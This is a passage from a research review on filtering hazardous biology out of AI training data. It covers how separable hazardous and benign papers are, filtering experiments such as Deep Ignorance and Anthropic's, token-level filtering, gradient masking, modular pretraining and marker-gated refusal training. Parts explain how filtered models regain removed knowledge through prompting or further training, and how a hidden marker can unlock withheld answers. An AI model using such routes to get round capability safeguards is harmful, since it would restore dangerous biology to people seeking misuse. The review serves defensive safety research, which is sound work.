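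Suppose that 70 of the 7,000 papers, or 1 per cent, contain hazardous biology. All 70 might be gain-only papers on one narrow topic that mostly cite one another, or all 70 might also report vaccine development. The published shares would be almost the same in both cases. Labelling the existing sample of 488 papers for hazard would identify only about five hazardous ones, too few to estimate what share of hazardous papers concern vaccines.

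The study also did not map citations, so it leaves open whether gain-of-function papers draw on the same earlier work as loss-of-function papers, or whether later authors cite the two kinds together. Gain-of-function and loss-of-function results share all their citations when they appear in the same paper, but only 29 per cent of the papers report both.

The classifier's performance may be the study's best evidence about separability. About 3 to 5.5 per cent of the candidates were gain- or loss-of-function papers, so random flagging would have been right that often, whereas 58 per cent of the papers the classifier flagged were correct. At that precision, it would wrongly flag roughly 2 to 3.4 per cent of the other candidates. This rate would be lower if the classifier ran on a larger collection, which is possible because the study's appendix mentions rough labels for more than 900,000 documents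 without explaining how these relate to the 159,227 candidates. Experts judged the test papers by reading them, which avoids the circularity of testing the classifier against the 201 rules.

Research that alters pathogens therefore has fairly distinctive wording, even compared with other research on pathogens. A newer language model would probably do better than a network trained on rough labels. However, CSET's classifier treated gain and loss of function as a single category, and experts had to read the papers to tell them apart. Separating hazardous papers from harmless ones within that category is harder still, and CSET did not attempt it.

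### Growth in pandemic research

The COVID-19 pandemic added a large amount of research on a single dangerous virus, which might have changed how much of the published literature is hazardous. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that some of this work is dual-use, but its figures cover all COVID-19 research, not just the dual-use work. It counts journal articles that named the disease or the virus in the title or abstract between January 2020 and early July 2021. The United States produced 52,281, the United Kingdom 21,600 and China 19,389. Six of the ten countries listed scored zero on an international index of dual-use oversight, and those six account for 45 per cent of the articles counted.

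These counts give the total number of papers but not the number that carry dual-use risk. The article describes the dual-use fraction of the pandemic response as small but does not estimate it. If the fraction were 0.1 per cent, the ten countries would have produced about 160 such papers, and at 1 per cent about 1,600. The totals also do not show whether the dual-use part grew faster or slower than the rest.

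The article lists six lines of pandemic research with dual-use potential and gives a benefit for each, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of outbreaks. This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it looks, because research with no benefit would not count as dual-use and so would not be on the list.

*Widening the Framework for Regulation of Dual-Use Research*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors (Sandbrink, Musunuri and Monrad), reports that publications on COVID-19 doubled about every 20 days between January and May 2020. This again covers all research on the disease. The paper's figures on US federal funding for vaccines that use one virus to carry part of another come closer to measuring a dual-use field. That funding grew by 0.9 per cent a year from 2009 to 2014, and by 14.3 per cent a year after the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014. Sandbrink and colleagues consider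 some of this research dual-use, because methods for improving a harmless carrier virus might also work on a dangerous one. But the same vaccines helped to control Ebola, and the funding totals don't separate growth in the research that worries them from growth in the rest.

### Who works on dangerous agents

The available evidence on who works with dangerous pathogens covers only a few groups of papers, but it suggests that most hazardous research does not come from a small, closed community. If it did, the papers would probably cite one another heavily and be fairly easy to set apart.

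The United States tightened its controls on anthrax, Ebola and other select agents in 2001 and 2002. Afterwards, more organisations published on both anthrax and Ebola, and they collaborated more. The research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. Authors entered and left the field faster than in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium used for comparison. The rules also made research more expensive, with spending per published paper rising severalfold. Discover's *Study Patriot Act made anthrax research 5 6x more expensive* quotes a researcher, Casman, who found that scientists in the field "all complained of the paperwork".

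Joint papers between US and foreign authors became more common in Ebola research but less common in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. A study that treated all select-agent research as a single category would have missed this difference.

The CSET results also suggest that the research community is open. Two thirds of the gain- and loss-of-function papers came from more than one institution. About 53 per cent of the papers had authors at US institutions and about 21 per cent had authors at Chinese institutions; some had both.

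These studies do not measure how much the people who do hazardous work also do benign work. The anthrax and Ebola papers include research on treatments and diagnosis, and a large, open network can still have few or no links to neighbouring ones. A more direct measure would be the share of people publishing hazardous papers who also publish on harmless subjects. Researchers could calculate it from existing databases once papers were labelled as hazardous or harmless.

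### Maps and labels from related fields

Some studies with relevant-sounding titles cover a different literature. Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru (2026), in *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)*, analysed 1,222 records from Scopus, a large commercial database of research. They drew a network of the 20 most used keywords, linking those that appear in the same papers. The United States accounts for 570 of the records, and annual output peaked at 112 in 2004, three years after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

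The keyword network centres on "biological warfare", "humans" and "bioterrorism". Two of those were search terms, so their prominence is unsurprising. More importantly, the search found papers that discuss biological threats by name, many of them about preparedness and policy. Unlike a public health official planning for an attack, a virologist whose results could help an attacker has no particular reason to use the word "bioterrorism". The network therefore shows how people write about biological threats, and may include few of the papers that contain hazardous results.

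Other studies use labels that are far too broad for this purpose. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) sorted whole subjects into high, medium and low tiers of dual-use potential and compared how China's international collaboration changed in each. The share of papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in high-tier subjects such as computer science and by 8 to 24 points in low-tier subjects such as nursing. Wagner calls the classification coarse, and it could not separate hazardous biology from beneficial work because both kinds of paper belong to the same subjects.

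As a side result, Wagner found that security-sensitive words became less common after 2018 in computer science papers by authors at Chinese institutions, while they became more common worldwide. Wagner attributes this to authors adjusting their language to avoid political attention. The samples were modest, at about 4,000 papers before the change and 5,000 after it, and a shift in research topics could produce the same pattern. But if biologists facing stricter rules also adjusted their language, a map based on wording would place their papers closer to benign work even though the knowledge in them had not changed. Citation maps should be less sensitive to this, because a paper's references are harder to disguise than its abstract.

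The largest estimate of dual-use research also reflects how the term was defined. *Science with military applications is cited more than civilian-only research* reports that 14 per cent of 600,000 papers published between 1981 and 2005 came from dual-use projects, meaning projects in any science with both civilian and military or security applications. That is at least ten times the loosest estimate for bioRxiv, but the two figures measure almost entirely different things. The paper also found that dual-use papers attract more citations than civilian ones. Nobody has shown that this holds for hazardous biology, but it would be important if it did, because heavily cited papers usually have links to many parts of the literature.

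### Where separation remains untested

Arranged from coarse to fine, the evidence runs out just before the distinction that matters.

| Distinction | Best available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research from physics and computing | Control group in the bioRxiv study | A language model scores the second group close to zero |
| Research that alters pathogens from other pathogen research | CSET's classifier | 58% precision at 80% recall |
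| Gain of function from loss of function | Expert reading of 488 papers | 29% of papers contain both |
| Hazardous from benign work on the same pathogens | None | Untested |

Separation clearly gets harder from the first row to the third. If that trend continues, the fourth row will be harder still, which would favour the broad view of hazardous biology. The trend may not continue, because the most dangerous papers may be unusual in ways that gain-of-function papers in general are not. BioTIER's top tier is based on roughly that idea.

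The studies support three narrower conclusions. Hazardous and benign research share many methods, so removing papers that use a particular technique would also remove much harmless work. They also share topics, because the pathogens researchers alter are the common ones that cause most disease and that vaccines target. The evidence on research communities is more limited, but it does not suggest a closed group whose papers a developer could remove as a block. These conclusions apply to broad categories such as gain of function and select agents, so they do not show how much benign work a developer would lose by removing only the few most hazardous papers.

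Most of the parts for a direct test already exist. *Exploring the relationship between the Engineering and Physical Sciences and the Health* (2014) mapped the technical terms in each of 21 fields of health and life science, then marked the engineering and physics terms to see where they fell. A biosecurity team could similarly map virology and immunology and mark the terms typical of hazardous papers, although access to its list of terms would have to be restricted. The team would also need to include multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, where prominent hazardous papers may well have appeared. The 2014 study left these out because it defined fields by specialist journals.

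Another approach uses embeddings. Chambers and Evans downloaded all of PubMed, more than 30 million records, and used a random sample of 100,000 to build a map on which they could place other papers. The map has no hazard labels. However, CSET drew its gain- and loss-of-function papers from the same database, so a team with access to both the map and those papers could place them among their neighbours and count the links.

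Expert labels for hazard are still missing, but they would not be very expensive to produce for this set of papers. At ten minutes per abstract, one expert could grade 7,000 papers in about 1,170 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work. A second expert would have to grade at least a sample of them independently. The team would also need to add reviews and purely computational papers, which CSET's selection mostly left out.

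## What overlap means for filtering whole documents

The overlap between hazardous and benign texts determines how many benign documents a filter removes for each hazardous one. As in the invented corpus, this ratio is low at first and rises steeply as recall increases beyond the part where hazardous documents are most concentrated. The rise starts at lower recall in subjects where hazardous and benign material are more entangled.

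Counting documents gives only a rough estimate of how much useful information filtering removes, because both benign and hazardous facts may survive in the remaining texts. To measure the actual loss, developers have to train models on filtered text and test them on biology. Two experiments from 2025 did this.

### Keywords and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. A late stage of 50 billion tokens mixed more web pages with research papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction exercises. The study trained some models on all of this text and others on filtered versions, with the same settings and number of tokens.

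The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to extract technical terms from papers labelled as biothreat proxy knowledge, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them counted as a hit. This caught 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 per cent in the late stage. A small classifier could then read the hits and clear the ones it judged benign. In the late stage it cut removal to 4.96 per cent of documents, so it cleared about 47 per cent of the keyword hits:

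(9.36 − 4.96) ÷ 9.36 ≈ 0.47

That share depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. The team chose a very cautious one, removing any hit that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02 per cent of late-stage documents, so it cleared 78 per cent of the hits.

The team did not check the filter's accuracy on the real training data, so neither figure measures precision. On a labelled test collection, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. Over a third of that collection was proxy knowledge, a far higher share than on the web, which tends to raise precision. But about a third of its benign documents were included because they had matched the keyword list, which tends to lower it. Precision on the real training data could therefore be higher or lower than 44 per cent.

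The two-stage filter's precision was probably low. The team published a few randomly chosen documents that it had removed, including a news report on oil prices that mentions COVID-19, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A better classifier would have kept all three, since they contain no knowledge of hazardous biology and share at most a few words with texts that do. The experiment does not separate losses like these, caused by a crude filter, from those that entanglement makes unavoidable because a document teaches hazardous and benign biology together.

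### What the filtered models lost and kept

A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so the team used two stricter versions. One drops 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The last column of the table gives the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on all three tests.

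| Main-stage filter | Late-stage filter | WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the classifier was used only in the late stage, filtering removed half of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version and 84 per cent on the other version. The team suspects that some of the remaining multiple-choice score reflects test-taking skill. It also checked whether the filtered model did badly because it had seen fewer exam-style questions. Extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice items raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so the gap between them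 probably reflects missing knowledge.

The second and third rows differ only in the late stage, where using keywords alone removed about 3.9 million more documents. Removing them did not clearly reduce proxy knowledge. One score was slightly higher and the other slightly lower, and these differences are too small to detect reliably with tests of about 1,000 questions. The MMLU score, however, fell by 1.6 points.

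Part of that difference may come from replacement. When the team used the classifier, it replaced the removed documents with others that had matched the keywords but that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science. Kyle O'Brien, one of the project's two lead researchers, later said that adding extra general biology in place of the removed text undid most of the damage to benign knowledge. A developer can therefore recover some of the benign knowledge lost to a filter if enough clean text covers the same material. Such text should be easy to find for cell biology but is probably harder to find for virology, because any replacement has to pass the same filter.

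The 2026 machine-learning conference version of *Deep Ignorance* shows results for biology questions separately from the rest of MMLU, but only as bars on a chart, without exact numbers. O'Brien summarizes them as showing that filtering did not notably lower biology scores. The school and college biology tests together have only about 450 questions, so a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

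A more serious limitation is that the team left virology and medical genetics out of this biology score because it judged that they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That choice made sense for checking whether the model still knew ordinary biology, but virology is where a biosecurity filter is most likely to do damage. The experiment is good evidence that a model can lose most of the proxy knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio and keep college biology. It doesn't show how much virology the model lost.

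In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, the team reports that removing about a tenth of the training data did little harm on most benchmarks, which it had not expected. It concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The small loss of general knowledge fits the idea that most benign facts appear in many places, but it is weaker evidence about specialised knowledge, which appears in fewer.

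### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Their unfiltered model answered 33.7 per cent of a set of WMDP questions correctly, and their filtered model 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the above-chance score:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If that margin is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22 to 44 per cent. The researchers also picked their threshold from a curve of results at many thresholds, so the reported figure may slightly overstate the reduction.

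By the same measure, *Deep Ignorance* removed between half and nearly all of the above-chance score. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because they covered different weapons and used different questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove.

The most useful result of Anthropic's experiment may be that a two-step filter failed to reduce the trained model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A large language model following written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller trained classifier scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run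 on all the training data, so the researchers tried adding it to the small classifier as a second step. With this combined filter, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones used in the test. The test also compared weapons questions with general science, so its benign texts were too different from the hazardous ones to measure separability properly.

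### Why Anthropic did not adopt filtering

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. According to Jerry Wei, filtering is attractive because nobody can trick a model into revealing knowledge it lacks, and such a model would be less useful to steal. But when the company filtered only information directly related to these weapons, the models' abilities in the area changed relatively little.

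Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful for science, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk was worth the loss to beneficial research. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. The company instead relies on separate classifiers that screen requests and answers.

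This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues asked whether a filter could reduce dangerous knowledge without a visible loss of useful knowledge, and found that it could, by 2.9 percentage points. Wei asked whether a filter could make a model truly unhelpful to someone seeking a weapon. A developer can achieve the first aim with little loss of useful knowledge, but the second may require losing much more. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly Anthropic found that loss to grow as more dangerous knowledge is removed.

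O'Brien replied that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Several of his questions bear directly on the price:

- **Which tests did Anthropic use?** A filter might greatly lower scores on textbook questions yet have little effect on long practical tasks designed by experts. If Anthropic used the second kind, its results could differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* without either being wrong.
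- **How good was the filter?** A simple list of forbidden words removes far more benign text than a filter with several stages, so a high price might reflect the filter more than the subject.
- **Did Anthropic replace the removed text?** If it did not, or if it made no attempt to repair the damage with further training on safe material, it may have overestimated the loss to science.
- **Did it run the broad experiments?** Wei's statement that success "likely would have required" removing very broad knowledge reads at least partly as a forecast.

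O'Brien also questioned who needs the knowledge. The scientists who use dual-use biology may be a small group, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then give more than 99 per cent of users a filtered model, and give registered biologists a copy trained further on the removed text. The overlap would be the same, but most of the harm it causes would disappear, because the people who most need the benign text would still have a model trained on it. However, the developer would have to verify those people, and could not restrict access to them once it had released the second model's weights.

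The two men were also thinking about different kinds of model. A company that keeps its weights private can screen every request, so a filter has to add enough protection beyond the other safeguards to justify the biology knowledge the model loses. The developer of an open-weight model has no such screen, and might therefore accept a loss that the company would reject.

### Why separating the text may not separate the ability

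Even with a perfect document filter, a model could still infer the removed knowledge from related biology or get it from a passage that someone puts in its prompt.

A reader of O'Brien's work suggested that a model with enough general scientific knowledge might reconstruct a dangerous fact from principles. Preventing this would mean removing that knowledge or weakening the model's reasoning.

*Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence that models of its size cannot infer the missing facts, because its filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately. The team proposes that filtering works for precise facts found in a small subset of documents, but fails for general tendencies that require no particular facts, such as producing toxic language. In other experiments, filtering toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

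This distinction leaves the most important case unresolved. Planning a complicated biological project takes general competence as well as precise facts, and a multiple-choice test mostly measures the facts. The models in the experiment were also weak for their size: the unfiltered one scored 53 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio, while comparable open-weight models scored between 61 and 72 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, and stronger ones may be able to infer what these could not.

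The second possibility is much better established. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, which depends on general biology and reading skill. No measurement of separability between papers would have predicted a different outcome.

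This matters more as models gain the ability to search. In 2025 the team argued that such a model would add little danger, because anyone able to supply the right text could read it themselves. O'Brien (2026) thinks the team underestimated how much AI agents would help even skilled people, and worries that the original paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He thinks filtering prevents learning but cannot protect an open-weight model by itself, because users can supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model on it. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. His view is now close to Wei's, at least on tools.

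A developer that keeps its model's weights closed could make use of the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping dual-use papers in a restricted library that a filtered model can consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then lose less from the filter, although letting the model read a few papers on demand is probably a poor substitute for training it on the whole field.

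### What happens when the boundary is clear

Models trained on protein sequences are a useful comparison because researchers can filter their training data without interpreting text. Sequence databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can separate viral proteins from the rest by taxonomy instead of relying on keywords or abstracts.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, tested this boundary on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, which learn by predicting hidden parts of a sequence. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resemble them, which made up 4.8 per cent of the database entries. With this clean boundary, the filter substantially worsened predictions on viral proteins, raising the error by 0.161 units at 650 million parameters, but changed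 the error on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 units at any size.

The effect also grew with the size of the model. The researchers tested how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, and compared the largest models with the smallest:

| Gain in agreement from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Unfiltered models | Models trained without viral proteins |
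|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The models that had never seen a viral protein gained only about 36 per cent as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, though the plausible range is wide, from 13 to 60 per cent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise found that filtering medical text became more effective as language models grew. These results are some evidence against the fear that larger models will infer what was filtered out.

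The filtered protein models improved on viral proteins as they grew, even though the gap between them and the unfiltered models widened. If danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a large enough filtered model could still reach it.

Widening the filter brought diminishing returns here too. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11 per cent of entries. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. The effect also varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss in sequence prediction, and it was the only family in which the researchers could be confident of any loss on the mutation test.

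Removing some viral families had little effect on the model's performance on others, which is encouraging for proposals to control only the most worrying data, such as the five-level scheme from Bloomfield and colleagues. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about filtering too narrowly. It examined a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The model's internal states still carried some information relevant to those viruses. When the model was trained further, what it learned transferred easily between closely related species but much less easily between more distant groups. A filter that removes one species and keeps its near relatives may therefore leave most of the useful information in place.

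The protein filter was not durable either. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and training on permitted non-viral data restored part of it. Full recovery cost more for larger models, but the cost was low even for the largest one tested. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

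The main problem with using this comparison to judge separability is that it divides proteins by taxonomy, into viral and non-viral, rather than by hazard. Most viral proteins pose no danger, and vaccine designers need to work with them. The study counts every loss of performance on viral proteins as a success, even when the loss damages benign virology. The equivalent for text would be to remove all of virology and then check that the model still understands botany. Wei objected that an effective filter would have to be roughly that broad, and the protein results are consistent with that objection.

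### What would settle the disagreement

The evidence on each side covers a limited range of models and tests, and none of it measures what happens to benign virology.

| Evidence | Models | Test of what the filter should remove | Closest benign knowledge tested | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge | School and college biology | Open |
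| Chen and colleagues | Medium size, not specified | Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge | Chemistry and biology exam questions | Closed |
| Jerry Wei's account | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Closed |
| The protein study | 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Predictions about viral proteins | Non-viral proteins | Not released, but meant to represent open models |

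*Deep Ignorance* makes a good case that filtering can remove specialised facts from a small model with little loss of general knowledge. Wei's account gives no figures, but it is relevant because it is the only one that concerns a developer's decision about much more capable models. The two are compatible, because a filter that works well on factual tests of small models might do little to stop a strong model from helping with a practical task.

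An experiment could decide between them by training models of several sizes, each size with a series of progressively wider filters, and replacing the removed text with general biology every time. Vetted experts would assess each model on practical tasks under restricted access. Researchers would also test the models on benign virology and immunology, which existing experiments left out or did not test separately. They could then plot the dangerous ability against the benign one as the filter widens.

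A large fall in the dangerous ability with little loss of virology ability would support the narrow view, while Wei's view would gain support if the dangerous ability persisted until virology ability had fallen sharply too. How the curve changes with model size would matter more than its position at any one size, because the models that worry policymakers are far larger than those in the published experiments.

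Small versions of this experiment are affordable. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the training runs for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. Only a few companies could repeat the work near the frontier. Anthropic may already have some of the results, and it could publish the curve without revealing which documents it removed or which tasks it tested.

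The researchers would need to run every test with and without access to search. If a filtered model with search turned out to be as dangerous as an unfiltered one, the slope of the curve would hardly matter to a developer that planned to give its model search, because even a filter that removed little beneficial science would barely reduce the danger.

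## Removing passages or parts of a model instead of documents

Hazardous knowledge might separate more cleanly from benign knowledge in units smaller than a document. Suppose a paper has 5,000 words, 200 of them hazardous. A document filter that catches the paper also discards its 4,800 benign words, which a passage filter would keep if its labels were right.

In a large archive, most of the benign text lost is in other papers that the filter flags by mistake. Suppose this paper is the only hazardous one among 1,000 of the same length, and the document filter wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then discards about 20 benign papers, or 100,000 words, on top of the 4,800 lost from this paper. A passage filter that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of all benign passages would lose nearly as much. But if each mistake comes from a single misleading passage, a passage filter might cut only 100 words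 from each of the 20 papers, or 2,000 words in all. The *Deep Ignorance* filter probably made this kind of mistake when it removed the article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

Filtering smaller units of text may also remove fragments that a document filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Preventing this with a document filter would have meant discarding many pages of ordinary English.

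### Filtering tokens

In that paper, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine, their proxy for hazardous biology, while preserving the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

To label every token, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these 600. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

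Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford ran it on a sample and trained a small classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for a similar classifier that labelled whole documents.

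They tested two ways of using the labels. Masking leaves a medical token in the text but never trains the model to predict it. The model still reads the token as context for later words, so it can learn a little medicine from it. Removal doesn't train the model to predict the token either, and it replaces the token with a blank marker. This hides the token completely but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

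Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the largest model with token removal, and about 1/30 for document filtering.

Predictions improve slowly with added computation, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean a 7,000-fold loss of medical knowledge. Other tests showed a smaller difference between the two filters. On two medical exams, both filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering made answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct, as graded by another language model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

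The largest token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text that each filter removed. When both filters lowered performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering lowered performance on biology less than document filtering did. However, they counted virology questions as medicine, the subject they were trying to remove. Like *Deep Ignorance*, their experiment therefore doesn't measure how much benign virology a model could keep.

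Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When the pair flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold could partly compensate. This also removed more benign text, but larger models could learn the benign subjects from what remained, with some loss of overall performance.

Token removal was the hardest form of filtering to reverse. To restore the largest model's medical performance, an attacker would need almost nine times as much medical text after token removal as after document filtering.

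### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A developer can also train a model on everything but confine what it learns about one subject to parameters that can later be deleted. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments that a training procedure calculates for a model's parameters after each batch of text. The researchers reserve a few per cent of each layer for the subject to forget, and then treat text in three ways:

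- Text with a "forget" label adjusts only the reserved parameters.
- Text with a confident "retain" label passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text adjusts all the parameters.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text, and compared the result with two document filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

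For any given level of general performance, gradient masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. With gradient masking, the model did worse on the three neighbouring subjects than with the narrow filter but better than with the broad one. It lost as much general knowledge as if it had been trained with 5 to 6 per cent less computation.

The narrow filter's result is evidence of entanglement. The filter removed no article labelled as medicine, chemistry or earth science, yet the model trained on the filtered text was worse at those subjects than one trained on all of Wikipedia. The removed biology articles evidently contained information that helps a model learn those subjects.

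Gradient masking copes much better than filtering with text that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the subject to forget. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

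leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from any text that the filter misses. In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved parameters specialise. Once they have learned some Spanish from labelled stories, training on unlabelled Spanish stories mostly updates them too. This may work less well for hazardous biology, which shares far more words and concepts with benign virology than Spanish does with English. Removing the reserved parameters could then delete some benign virology and leave some hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model.

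Modular pretraining adds new parameters instead of reserving existing ones. Roland and colleagues gave their 800-million-parameter model a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens per subject. Training on virology text always updated the virology module, but updated the general parameters only half the time. Updating them more often would have made the model better at virology, but would have left more virology knowledge in them after the module was removed. When training on general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the model would work with or without it.

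A model's score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same performance, so a score of 1 means the two perform equally well. In a small test on children's stories, modular pretraining scored 0.94 on general topics and 0.95 on specialist topics whose modules stayed on. Separately trained, filtered models scored 0.96 on both. Modular pretraining performed slightly worse than filtering, but it produced every version of the model in a single training run.

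In the 800-million-parameter model, modular pretraining's advantage over filtering appeared when half the training data had no labels. The score on subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 with modular pretraining and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. Roland and colleagues removed these labels at random, and their summary lists non-random errors as an open question. A real classifier would probably tend to overlook hazards described in unusual or harmless-sounding language, and a module might fail to absorb the same texts.

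The experiment provides little information about damage to nearby knowledge. The general test text mixed web pages, scientific papers and code, so a serious loss of immunology knowledge might barely change the average. The virology module also held both benign and hazardous virology, so deleting it removed both.

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. With the module removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models on virology. But as with the protein models, the larger models still did better on the removed subject than the smaller ones.

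### Marking hazardous sentences instead of removing them

Lee and colleagues keep hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model uses it. They argue that hazardous and benign biology share too many concepts for clean removal, and that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it should withhold.

Token Inoculation places a special marker before each sentence that scores as hazardous and continues training an existing model on the marked text. The model then learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker precedes the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions without the marker. The public version runs without the marker, so it should refuse hazardous questions.

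The best results on multiple-choice questions came from marking about 40 per cent of the sentences in a collection of papers related to WMDP-Bio. Marking 25 per cent left more hazardous knowledge accessible, and marking 86 per cent lowered the virology score. The sentences were selected by a score based on wording, which in one published example selected a harmless statement about which immune cells control a common virus, so these percentages do not estimate how much of the collection is hazardous.

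In the main test of a 14-billion-parameter model, Token Inoculation reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell much less, from 53.6 to 48.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training reduced the WMDP-Bio score to an even lower 1.9 per cent, but it made the model refuse 97 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 33 under Token Inoculation.

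The costs were larger when Lee and colleagues tested the model in the chat format that a public service would use:

| Questions | Correct, original model | Correct, Token Inoculation | Refused, Token Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 79.2% | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| MMLU virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| MMLU biology | 89.6% | 66.4% | 20.4% |
| MMLU outside science and technology | 79.4% | 89.2% | 0.1% |

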